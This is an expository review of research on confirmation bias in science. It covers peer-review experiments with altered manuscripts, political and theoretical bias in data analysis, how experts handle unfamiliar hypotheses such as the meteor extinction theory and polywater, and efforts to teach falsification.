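The written comments are more worrying, because most were negative and the careful studies did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the careless ones. The sceptics were less critical of the careful studies, but the parapsychologists criticized both kinds equally. Experts who can find fault with any study may not notice that they look harder for flaws when they dislike the result.

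In both parts of the research, Koehler found a larger agreement effect on general judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, than on specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. This fits the Bayesian defence, under which readers may suspect hidden faults but may not mark down features the report describes. It also suggests that editors would get fairer answers by asking referees narrower questions.

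### Positive results and welcome results

In 2010, Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues published a much larger experiment. They invented a clinical trial and submitted it to two orthopaedic journals, where 210 reviewers assessed it. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, some reviewers read a version with a positive finding and others read a version that found no difference. The methods sections were identical, and the researchers had planted errors in both versions.

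About 97% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the no-difference version. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. They rated the methods 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other. This is better evidence than Mahoney's that a study's result affects how many faults reviewers report, because it comes from many more reviewers and from deliberately planted errors.

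But a preference for positive results differs from a preference for one's own theory. For example, a surgeon who believes that two treatments work equally well, but prefers the version of a trial that finds a difference, is favouring a result that contradicts her belief. Emerson's experiment compared average ratings of the two versions, so it can't show how far each reviewer's verdict depended on prior beliefs. Mahoney's swapped data separate the two preferences, since both of his clear versions reported a positive finding.

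Valuing positive results can also be reasonable. Suppose that a trial detects a real difference 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. A positive result multiplies the odds that the difference is real by 16, while a negative result divides them by only 4.75. An editor with limited space could therefore prefer the positive trial because it is more informative. This doesn't explain why reviewers would find only half as many errors in the positive trial.

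A later field experiment found a weaker preference. Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, added an invented abstract to the real submissions to a conference they were organizing. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, reports that 127 reviewers saw either a statistically significant result or a non-significant one. Reviewers scored the significant version about one point higher out of ten (p = 0.039). Whether the abstract described the study as original or as a replication made no difference. Elson and colleagues thought the bias was too small to have noticeably affected which papers the conference accepted.

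It is hard to know whether journal reviewers would be more or less biased. The abstracts had at most 300 words, so reviewers had little to judge except the result, and this might have exaggerated the effect. On the other hand, the conference's leaders were unusually concerned about publication bias, and their concern might have reduced the effect. The keynote speaker was Neuroskeptic, an anonymous blogger who often writes about the problem.

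Studies of real submissions give less certain answers because the papers differ in more than their results. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* compares submitted medical manuscripts with positive and negative results. After adjustment for quality and other characteristics, manuscripts with positive results had 1.30 times the odds of publication (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96). That interval is compatible with no bias and with odds nearly twice as high. Acceptance rates could also be similar despite a bias against negative results if researchers submit only their best negative studies.

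### Political loyalties and schools of thought

Other experiments have used conclusions that appeal to one political side. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe a study by Abramowitz and colleagues in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. In one version, the activists had greater well-being than other students, and in the other they had less. Left-leaning psychologists ranked the manuscript significantly higher when the activists had greater well-being. This experiment improves on Mahoney's by relating the reviewers' judgments to their own politics.

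Finseraas and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which Norwegian researchers rated an invented study of relations between a majority and a minority. The researchers rated the same research design more highly when its conclusion supported left-liberal views. Both experiments show that scientists can favour conclusions they like, but political sympathy may affect them differently from commitment to a scientific theory.

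Bias towards a theory is harder to find in real reviews, because nobody records which theory each reviewer holds. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, used professional connections as a clue to this. They obtained the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012, and worked out how closely each reviewer was connected to the manuscript's authors. Some reviewers had written papers with one of the authors, others only with a co-author of an author, and the rest were more distant.

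On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), reviewers gave about 0.11 points more for each step closer to the authors, as if about one reviewer in nine had chosen a verdict one category more favourable. Teplitskiy and colleagues also found a gap between the co-authors of co-authors and still more distant reviewers. Neither group had much to gain from favouritism, so helping friends is probably not the whole explanation. Differences of taste are also a less likely explanation than at most journals, because PLOS ONE asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, not whether it is important or new.

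Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore suggest that scientists who are close in the network often belong to the same school of thought. Neuroscientists disagree, for example, about whether studying individual neurons can explain how networks of neurons behave, and about how well findings in mice apply to humans. A reviewer who shares an author's assumptions may judge an experiment sound when a reviewer from another school thinks it is seriously flawed.

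This is plausible, but the study measured reviewers' connections to authors, not their beliefs. Reviewers closer to the authors might also understand their methods better, so their higher ratings might be more accurate. Teplitskiy and colleagues had no independent measure of the manuscripts' quality, so they could not tell whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too strict. Reviewers also knew who the authors were, and authors had nominated more than half of the reviewers who were their former co-authors. Authors might have nominated these reviewers because they shared a theory or simply because they were on good terms.

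The differences between schools were small compared with the general disagreement. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among the PLOS ONE reviewers was 0.19. Mahoney's reviewers expected their agreement on the methods to be 0.69, but it was 0.03. A paper's chance of acceptance therefore depends heavily on which reviewers the editor picks, even if none of them favors a particular theory.

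### Many teams with the same data

Scientists have more freedom when they analyse data themselves than when they review a finished paper. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) measured how much that freedom can affect results. They gave 71 teams, with a total of 158 researchers, the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. No two teams made all the same major decisions or got the same set of results. The estimated effects from their 1,253 statistical models ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

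Before analyzing the data, the researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The original project concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in their results. Breznau, who had led that project, later reexamined the question with Borjas, and they reached the opposite conclusion.

The average estimates hardly differed: 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. The statistically significant results differed more clearly. Opponents of immigration found a significant negative effect in 11.9% of their models, compared with 2.8% for supporters. Supporters found a significant positive effect in 5.9% of theirs, compared with 3.7% for opponents. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and other characteristics, the gap between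 the supporters' and opponents' averages grew from 0.033 to 0.085, enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd.

They traced about two-thirds of this gap to combinations of five decisions. For example, teams could count the immigrants living in a country or the number arriving each year, and include or leave out the 2016 survey. Each choice could look reasonable on its own. Borjas and Breznau argue that the original analysis missed the effect because it held such choices constant when comparing researchers, which would hide any effect that worked through those choices.

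Borjas and Breznau's argument about the choices is sound, but the effect itself is in doubt. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but found that the effect depended on how Borjas and Breznau had classified the teams' disciplines. Borjas and Breznau compared teams only within the same disciplinary category, so four teams that were alone in their categories did not contribute to the estimate. These teams had produced 80 results that went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the earlier study's way of constructing and weighting the results.

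In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions. They also report an effect in 88% of 883 alternative models, at a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found a significant effect only in the original model and two close variants. These counts can't settle the dispute, because each side chose which models to include.

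An effect that depends on four teams out of 71 is weak evidence, whether the coding was a mistake or a defensible choice. Only nine teams opposed immigration, and the researchers' views were not randomly assigned. It is also unclear which answer each side would have wanted. One reader of the article about the dispute remarked that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for social programmes.

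Other researchers in the project also reviewed each team's methods without knowing whose they were or what results they had produced. They gave the moderate teams higher scores (0.35, in standardized units) than the teams that opposed immigration (0.03) or supported it (−0.33). Strong views may lead to worse methods. But all the teams had begun by reproducing an earlier study that found no effect, so reviewers may instead have preferred methods close to that study's. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional method could be closer to the truth.

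The project does show how much freedom a biased analyst would have to choose a result. Suppose that immigration has no effect, and that each reasonable analysis is equally likely to give a slightly positive or slightly negative answer. A researcher who tries up to three independent analyses, stopping at the first positive answer, will get a positive answer 87.5% of the time. She could sincerely believe that each new analysis was better than the last. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may stop searching when they find an appealing result, but nobody recorded the analyses that the teams tried and abandoned.

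### What training changes

Scientific training doesn't seem to remove the agreement effect. Koehler found it in both graduate students and working scientists. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people outside these specialist groups to predict a study's outcome before reading about it. The participants rated the methods more highly when the results confirmed their predictions. The materials and rating scales in these studies differ too much to tell whether scientists are more or less biased than other people by comparing effect sizes.

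Mahoney and DeMonbreun gave reasoning problems to 30 scientists and 15 Protestant ministers with relatively little education. Both groups mostly tried to confirm their hypotheses, but the ministers used disconfirming logic almost twice as often. In a separate survey, more than half of the scientists failed to recognize a basic form of falsification as valid, namely that a theory is false if it implies a result that does not occur. The group of ministers was small, and seeking disconfirmation isn't always the best way to test a hypothesis. But the survey suggests that many scientists work without an explicit grasp of the logic that Popper thought they should follow.

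Training does give people more ways to criticize a study, though they may use them selectively. Kaplan interviewed ten undergraduates who had done well in a statistics course. They read about a heart drug, a diet and a telepathy experiment. None brought up the design of the drug or diet study without prompting, but several criticized the telepathy experiment. Those who doubted telepathy objected mainly that the receivers had only four pictures or clips to choose from, although the statistical test already allowed for this. Two who believed in telepathy blamed inexperienced participants for the part of the experiment that had found no effect. Kaplan treats this as a pilot study because it included so few students, but it shows how people can use their knowledge of methods to object to whichever result they find hard to believe.

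Scientists can also be partial when their own work is being judged. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports that authors rated reviews of their own papers 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the review recommended acceptance. The ratings did not affect the decision on the paper, so authors had nothing to gain from them. An author with good reason to think her paper is sound may also have good reason to think that a reviewer who rejected it misunderstood it. But authors also gave favourable reviews higher marks for coverage and constructiveness, and a review can be thorough and helpful even if its verdict is wrong.

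The experiments with altered papers are the best evidence that results influence scientists' ratings, because the papers differed only in their results. Several researchers have found the effect with different materials, so it doesn't depend on Mahoney's small groups. The effect's usual size is much less certain. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of randomized experiments in working peer-review systems, notes that little research of this kind has examined what causes reviewers' decisions. The field experiments described here mostly varied whether a result was positive, so they provide little evidence of how strongly reviewers favour their own theories when they review real papers.

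## How experts judge unfamiliar hypotheses

Mahoney's behaviourists and Koehler's parapsychologists knew both sides of the disputes they were judging. When a hypothesis is new, experts know what the established theory predicts and how to test it, but they know much less about the new hypothesis. They may judge it unfairly even if they don't dislike it, because they are using habits they formed while working with the established theory.

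### How a new idea gets an unfair hearing

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that a meteor struck the Earth about 66 million years ago and wiped out the dinosaurs. Their main evidence was an unusually high concentration of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in a thin layer of clay from that time. A palaeontologist might think the extinctions were gradual, and know that fossils of many species peter out in the last few metres of rock below the clay.

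A palaeontologist who favours gradual decline may not work out what sudden extinction predicts. A gradual decline would make the fossils peter out, so when she sees that pattern she counts it as evidence for her view. But fossils are scarce, and the last one found of a species usually lies some way below the level at which the species died out. If a species leaves one fossil per metre of rock on average, the gap will average about a metre. Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out in 1982 that species that all died on the same day would therefore seem to disappear one after another. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the palaeontologist needs the probability of the pattern under sudden extinction as well as under gradual decline. If she compared the two, she would find that the fossils don't favour either theory much.

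A scientist may also interpret the iridium in a way that fits her theory. *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) describes some scientists who accepted the measurements but attributed the iridium to normal seepage from the limestone above the clay. This was a reasonable suggestion, but it would become bias if she settled on it without asking whether seepage explained the iridium as well as a meteor did.

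People can very quickly start judging data by whether it fits their theory. *The Theory-Ladenness of Data* describes an experiment in which some participants read evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and others read evidence that they were warm-blooded. Each group came to believe strongly in the theory it had read about. Both groups then saw the same new piece of data, and participants found it more believable when it fitted their theory, even though they had no career or reputation at stake. Some of the difference may have been reasonable, since a result that conflicts with good evidence is more likely to be a mistake.

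The palaeontologist will probably check the iridium measurements for contamination more carefully than she checks her own fossil counts. This does no harm if she remembers that she checked the fossil counts less carefully.

Finally, she may choose tests that barely distinguish the two theories. Suppose she finds fossils petering out at ten more sites, and this pattern is 1.1 times as probable at each site under gradual extinction as under sudden extinction. If the sites provide independent evidence, together they should multiply the odds on her theory by about 2.6. If she wrongly thinks that each site doubles the odds, she will multiply them by 1,024. Looking for a crater of the right size and age would be a much better test, but she is unlikely to think of it unless she has worked out what an impact would leave behind.

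Failing to work out a new theory's predictions does the most damage, because experts who don't know what the theory predicts also choose worse tests of it. The evidence for this sequence is piecemeal, and much of it comes from students reasoning about other problems.

Supporters of the meteor hypothesis can make the same mistakes in its favor. They may take the iridium as proof of an impact without asking what else could have produced it. Some volcanic magma also contains iridium, and a long period of intense eruptions could have caused the extinctions too. They may find fault with the fossil record while accepting any crater of roughly the right age. They have also spent months imagining that their idea is true, which tends to make it seem more probable.

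### Seven responses to awkward results

Chinn and Brewer distinguish seven ways in which people respond to data that contradict their theory, and give a historical example of each:

| Response | Accepts the data? | Changes the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | After the rise of thermodynamics, scientists stopped mentioning that hot water can freeze faster than cold |
| Rejection | No, and gives a reason | No | Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft dismissed each other's measurements of electric charge |
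| Exclusion | Yes, or undecided | No | Physicists treated Brownian motion as a problem for some other field |
| Abeyance | Yes, but can't explain them yet | No | Ampère set aside one of his own experiments for over two years |
| Reinterpretation | Yes | No | Geologists attributed the iridium to seepage |
| Peripheral change | Yes | In its details | A critic of Galileo saw mountains on the Moon and put them inside a perfect, transparent crystal sphere |
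| Theory change | Yes | At its core | Chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen |

None of these responses is always a mistake. Ampère eventually modified his theory to explain his experiment, and he would have gained little by abandoning the theory two years earlier. Physicists still dispute whether hot water freezes faster than cold water, so those who ignored the claim may not have overlooked anything important. The crystal sphere is harder to defend, because nobody could see it and its only purpose was to save the belief that the Moon was perfectly round.

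Ehrenhaft accused Millikan of discarding good data to support the theory that charge comes in equal units. Millikan replied that Ehrenhaft was mixing bad data with good and so producing false evidence against the theory. The classification puts both men in the same row, although Millikan was right about the charge. It describes what people do with a result, so one has to examine their reasons to learn whether they were biased.

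Chinn and Brewer also tested how the strength of a belief affects these responses. They gave 54 undergraduates a text about the meteor theory. Some read five pages of varied evidence, including the discovery of a suitable crater, while others read only about the iridium. All then read two pieces of evidence against the theory, along with a rival theory about volcanoes. For example, some read that a scientist had used a small laboratory model to calculate that a meteor's dust would have blocked all sunlight for 18 months and killed everything. Since life survived, the scientist concluded that no meteor had struck.

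At the end, students who had read the longer text rated their belief in the meteor theory at 7.2 out of 10 and in the volcano theory at 4.3. The others rated the meteor theory at 4.5 and the volcano theory at 6.1. The students who held on to the meteor theory had seen more evidence for it, so this difference isn't evidence of bias.

Students rejected the contrary evidence about equally often after the long text (57% of responses) and the short one (54%). The experimenters had added facts to some of the texts that students could use to reject or reinterpret the evidence, but only four students used them. Most relied on what they already knew. One objected that the Earth was too big and too different to be represented by "some small rock in a laboratory", which is a fair criticism. An expert knows far more such objections, so she is better at criticizing bad ideas, but she will also seldom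 run out of reasons to reject a good one.

### Homeopathy, astrology and telepathy

In 2000 Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow published an experiment on how reviewers treat unconventional medicine. According to the journalist Geoff Watts, they invented a short, well-designed trial of an appetite suppressant and attributed it to researchers at a fictitious institute in Vienna. The remedy was hydroxycitrate, a conventional drug, in one version and homeopathic sulphur in the other. Garrow edited the European Journal of Clinical Nutrition, so he could send the papers to reviewers on its notepaper.

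The reviewers rated the homeopathic paper significantly lower for importance, on a scale from "trivial even if true" to a major contribution. But their ratings of eight specific aspects, including the methods and the reliability, did not differ significantly between the versions. Watts suggests that the reviewers found no particular fault and followed "a gut dislike".

A low prior probability could also explain part of this pattern. A reviewer who thinks homeopathy can't work will suspect that the positive result is a fluke, even if she can't fault the methods. But this doubt shouldn't lower her rating of the result's importance, because if homeopathic sulphur really did suppress appetite, it would be a more important discovery than another conventional drug. Reviewers may have rated the result as less important because they thought it was false. Masnick and Zimmerman found something similar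 in people outside these specialist groups, who rated findings as less important and less interesting when the findings contradicted their predictions.

Garrow was surprised at how small the gap was. He thought a sound trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of being published in an orthodox journal, and that journals publish few such trials because researchers do few of them.

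*Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies* reports a similar experiment with 100 people with a background in psychology. Half read an abstract about parapsychology and half read a virtually identical one about neuroscience. They rated the neuroscience findings as stronger, more valid and more reliable. Among those who read about parapsychology, those more inclined to believe in it gave higher ratings. As in Koehler's survey on telepathy, both believers and doubters judged the work by whether it agreed with their views. In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) extended this line of work to abstracts about astrology and interpreted their results as further evidence of confirmation bias in scientific psychology.

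People who have no established theory to defend can make the opposite mistake. Thompson and Radell (2021), in *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, gave 600 students and members of the public a short news article about a new therapy for losing weight. It was either cognitive behavioural therapy, which has good evidence behind it, or an invented treatment in which a therapist sent messages telepathically into the dieter's mind. Here is how likely participants thought it was that the therapy worked, on average:

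| What the article said | Cognitive behavioural therapy | Telepathic therapy |
|---|---|---|
| The study is still in progress | 54% | 48% |
| The therapy produced a significant difference | 69% | 63% |
| The same, with the researchers' comments on plausibility | 67% | 49% |

Judging by the averages, participants gave the results for the two therapies about equal weight, treating each as if it had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Their mistake was to give telepathy nearly an even chance before seeing any results. Knowing more statistics didn't make them more sceptical. When the researchers in the article explained that the telepathic result was probably a fluke, the average estimate fell to about its level before the results, and 37% of participants gave the therapy a chance of 30% or less, compared with 16% without the explanation.

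An expert's doubt about a far-fetched claim can reflect valuable knowledge that the public lacks. Experiments with homeopathy and telepathy can show that reviewers treat unconventional claims differently, but most scientists have good reason to doubt these particular claims. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how experts would treat an unfamiliar idea that had a reasonable chance of being true.

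### Novelty in grants and journals

Two large studies of ordinary science reached opposite conclusions about novelty. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped run a real grant competition at an American medical school, which drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished medical scientists, only some of whom worked on endocrine disease, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

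A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. This held after the researchers controlled for topic, proposal length and the applicant's record.

Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about one point between the most distant evaluators and the closest. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more in a proposal, mostly problems. The researchers found no sign that these experts were especially harsh on novel proposals, as would be expected if they were protecting their own theories. Their preferred explanation for the low scores of novel proposals is that people misunderstand new ideas when they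 interpret them through existing knowledge, much like the palaeontologist. They can't rule out that very novel proposals really are less likely to succeed.

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, including the leading biology journal Cell and 47 journals in the physical sciences. They treated a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth.

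Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Reviewers' recommendations hardly depended on novelty overall, though reviewers for the physics journals somewhat favoured it. Editors at Cell were 14.5 percentage points more likely to send the most novel manuscripts out for review and, among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, 18.1 points more likely to accept the most novel ones. Across all the journals, manuscripts did best if they combined mostly conventional references with some unusual ones.

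Teplitskiy and colleagues could usually measure a manuscript's novelty only if some journal had eventually published it, and they were missing about half of Cell's rejected manuscripts. Suppose a journal accepts 30 of 100 novel manuscripts and 30 of 100 conventional ones. If other journals later publish 30 of the rejected novel manuscripts and 40 of the rejected conventional ones, the novel manuscripts will appear to have a higher acceptance rate, 50% (30 of 60) rather than 43% (30 of 70), because more of the rejected ones are missing from the data. Teplitskiy and colleagues think a serious distortion is unlikely, partly because novelty also predicted acceptance in a group of manuscripts for which they had the original versions.

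Neither study measured whether an idea contradicted its judges' beliefs. A proposal can be the first to combine two keywords without contradicting any theory, and a paper with an ordinary reference list can still contradict what everyone in the field believes. The studies are therefore better evidence of caution towards unusual work than of confirmation bias.

### Before and after the results

The two findings may both be right, because grant evaluators judge an idea before anybody has tested it, while journal reviewers can see the results. *Is novel research worth doing?* suggests that doubts and misunderstandings may matter more at the earlier stage, when uncertainty is greatest. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a study of the European Research Council that supports this. The study found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk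 research, mainly in the first round, when panel members had only a brief description of the project and the applicant's CV.

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, show that the timing could matter even if nobody is biased. In their model, scientists value results that change what their colleagues believe. Gross summarizes the value of an experiment as:

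Value of experiment = sum over outcomes of (probability of outcome × value of outcome)

Suppose a scientist has two ideas and could settle either with one experiment. Everyone gives the safe idea a 50% chance of being true, so the result will change her colleagues' confidence by 50 points either way. Her colleagues give the unusual idea a 5% chance, but she gives it 60%. Their confidence will rise by 95 points if the unusual idea is true and fall by only 5 if it is false.

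A scientist might think an unusual hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true when her colleagues give it only 5%. An experiment that settled the question would move her colleagues' beliefs by 95 points if the hypothesis were true and by 5 points if it were false. A grant panel that shares her colleagues' beliefs expects an average change of 9.5 points (0.05 × 95 + 0.95 × 5), so it will prefer a safe experiment that it expects to change beliefs more. She expects a change of 59 points (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 5), which is more than she expects from the safe experiment, so she will prefer the unusual one. If she does it without the grant and the hypothesis turns out to be true, a journal will prefer her result to the safe one because it moves her colleagues' beliefs by 95 points.

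This assumes that colleagues trust the experiment. If they suspect a mistake, a surprising result will change their views less, and Mahoney's reviewers were quick to suspect one. Even so, the model is a good reason not to treat the low scores in the grant competition as proof of bias. The model also means that the journals' preference for novelty doesn't show that novel ideas have a fair chance overall, because scientists may have abandoned many of them for lack of funding.

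Another explanation is that agencies average reviewers' scores. *Choose Your Moments* argues that this works against novel ideas because they seldom get consistently high ratings. In its experiment, biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed more. But novel work did not divide evaluators more than other work in either the grant competition or the journals, so averaging probably does not explain much there.

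A researcher's reputation may matter as well. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study in which competitive funding was associated with more novel research by high-status scientists but less novel research by low-status ones. A panel may reasonably trust an established scientist to make a strange idea work, but it may also give her the benefit of the doubt because of her status.

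### Late recognition

Scientists may not take up a new idea even after it is published. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan tracked citations of published papers. *Bias against novelty in science*, an LSE summary of their work, reports that moderately novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited only when the researchers counted citations for at least nine years. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with an Impact Factor 18% lower than for comparable papers. Impact Factor measures how often other papers cite a journal.

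Wang and colleagues suggest that novel papers have trouble getting into leading journals. That seems to conflict with the preference for novelty at Cell, but their data included only published papers, so they couldn't tell whether leading journals had rejected the novel ones or never received them. The novel papers' slow start could mean that scientists resisted the ideas or that they needed years to learn how to use them. Novel papers did gain more citations from other fields, though not from their own. Specialists could have been protecting the old view, or they could have understood the papers' weaknesses better than outsiders did.

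The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by examining life science fields after an eminent researcher died prematurely. The researcher's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the researcher published more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

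The state of the field did not cause these deaths, so they provide better evidence than a comparison of fields with and without a dominant figure. But they don't show that the eminent scientists had judged rival ideas unfairly. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a living leader. An outsider may stay away because she expects a biased review or doubts that she can compete with a brilliant rival, or because the leader's group is already doing the most promising work.

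### Other reasons for saying no

A reviewer who rejects an unfamiliar hypothesis may be biased, or she may have considered it fairly and given it a low prior probability. If the low prior is her reason, she should demand equally strong evidence for an equally improbable claim that supports her own theory. If she accepts weaker evidence for that claim, she can't defend the rejection by citing the low prior.

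An evaluator may also lack the expertise to understand the proposal. This doesn't always make people harsh, since the evaluators whose expertise was furthest from a proposal's subject gave higher scores in the grant competition. But a very novel proposal can be unfamiliar even to the closest expert. If an evaluator rejects an idea because she misunderstands it, a clear explanation of what it predicts should change her verdict.

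A grant reviewer who is averse to risk may fully understand an idea and still reject it. She might think one proposal has a 10% chance of a major discovery and another has a 90% chance of a minor result, and choose the second because her agency has to show that its money produced something. Asking her for a probability would distinguish risk aversion from bias, because she could give the same figure as the applicant and still reject the proposal.

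A reviewer whose interests are threatened could believe that a rival is right and still reject the proposal to protect her own funding, which would be deliberate partiality rather than confirmation bias. Her interests can also influence her without her noticing, for example by making her look harder for flaws, and they are then a cause of confirmation bias. The grant competition provides some evidence against both effects, since evaluators close to a proposal's subject marked it down for novelty no more than those further from it did. But the proposals were short, the reviewing was anonymous and the prizes were small, so the evaluators may have had little to fear.

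### Polywater

Experts can also accept unfamiliar hypotheses too readily. In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin found a strange liquid in very narrow glass tubes where water vapour had condensed. Boris Deryagin, a leading physical chemist in Moscow, took up the work. The liquid was denser and more viscous than ordinary water and froze at a much lower temperature. In 1969 a group of American chemists reported that its infrared spectrum matched no known substance. They proposed that the water molecules had joined into a polymer, which they called polywater. Hundreds of papers followed, and one scientist warned in Nature that the substance might spread and turn the Earth's water into polywater.

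Some chemists suspected from the start that the samples were contaminated. Dissolved impurities also make water denser and lower its freezing point, so these properties did little to distinguish polywater from impure water. The samples were so small that they were hard to analyse. When Denis Rousseau and others analysed them, they found substantial impurities, and Rousseau showed that his own sweat had an infrared spectrum very similar to that of polywater. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the results.

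Polywater's supporters made the same mistake as the palaeontologist, but in favour of the unfamiliar hypothesis. They worked out in detail what a polymer of water would be like, but gave too little thought to what contamination would look like. They also neglected some implications of their own idea. The physicist Richard Feynman reportedly said that if polywater existed, there would be an animal that drank water, excreted polywater and lived on the energy released. A more stable form of water should also have been common in nature, but nobody had found any.

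Not everyone who worked on polywater deserves blame. A chemist who gave it a 5% chance of being real could sensibly spend a few weeks testing it, because the discovery would have been so important. The error was believing in polywater before anyone had ruled out the most ordinary explanation.

### The rejected ideas nobody counts

Critics of peer review often cite good ideas that experts rejected. Continental drift is a common example, and Teplitskiy and colleagues mention Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, which Nature reportedly turned down as "too removed from reality". They point out that such case studies tend to include reviewers' failures to value novel work and leave out their successes.

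Suppose one field considers 20 unconventional ideas that are true and rejects 10 of them, while another considers 200 and also rejects 10. A historian could list ten wrongly rejected ideas in each field, although the first field is ten times as likely to reject a true idea.

Suppose also that both fields reject 95% of the false ideas, so the first rightly rejects 931 ideas and the second 9,310. We need these numbers, as well as the ten mistakes, to judge how far to trust a rejection. About 1% of the ideas rejected in the first field are true, compared with about 0.1% in the second. But a low figure can be misleading, because the first field still rejects half of its true ideas. To detect that, the historian would also need to know how many true ideas the field accepted.

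Such numbers are hard to collect. Historians remember polywater because so many people believed in it, but most false ideas that experts dismissed at once left little record. True ideas that were dismissed and never revived are also missing, and including them would make the experts look worse.

*The myth of delayed recognition*, published in The Scientist, reports a search of the citation histories of 450,000 articles indexed in 1980 for papers that other scientists rarely cited for five years and then cited heavily during the next 15. It concludes that such papers are rare. This is better evidence than a collection of famous cases, because the search included papers that stayed obscure. But it could not identify neglected ideas that scientists never came to recognize, or find papers that every journal had rejected.

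## Can individual scientists learn to reason with less bias?

A palaeontologist who hasn't worked out what a sudden extinction would leave in the rocks could presumably learn to do so. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to teach people such habits, at first by simply telling them to look for evidence against their own hypotheses.

### Instructions to falsify

In 1977 Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney built an artificial universe on a computer. Students watched particles fly across a screen and stop near some of the shapes on it. The first displays suggested that triangles stopped the particles, but whether a shape stopped them depended on its brightness. Each student formed a hypothesis and then chose one display from each of a series of new pairs. One display in each pair would probably confirm the hypothesis, and the other would let the student test a different explanation.

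The experimenters told some students to try to disprove their hypotheses and others to try to confirm them. Both groups picked the confirming screen roughly 70% of the time. But students who happened to get a clear refutation usually gave up the wrong hypothesis. In 1978 the same researchers gave 16 students about ten hours to explore a more complicated universe. Half had learned why scientists should try to disprove their ideas, but this made little difference to how they worked.

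Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980), in *Strategies of Rule Discovery in an Inference Task*, gave students similar instructions for Wason's number task. This time the students changed how they tested their hypotheses, but they were no better at finding the rule.

Wanting to falsify a hypothesis isn't enough to know which test to run. A student who thinks the rule is "even numbers going up in twos" could try 6-4-2 or 1-7-23, which are both negative tests because her rule excludes them. She would get the "no" she expected for 6-4-2 but a "yes" for 1-7-23, which would prove her wrong. To see that 1-7-23 is the better choice, she needs some idea of what else the rule might be.

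Instructing students to try to falsify their guesses may also matter less when someone else will tell them if they are wrong. In Wason's version of the task, the experimenter soon told students if the rule they announced was wrong, so they had less need to test it themselves. Michael and Margaret Gorman had more success with the instruction in 1984, when they stopped students from checking their guesses with the experimenter.

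In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German police officers a description of a real Dutch murder for which a court had convicted an innocent man. In a first analysis, some officers had to name a suspect and others had to sketch two possible scenarios. They all then read new evidence, which left the man at most seven minutes to commit the crime. Half the officers listed ways in which this evidence supported their analysis, and the other half listed ways in which it contradicted it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the four groups' average ratings of the man's guilt were all between 42 and 45.

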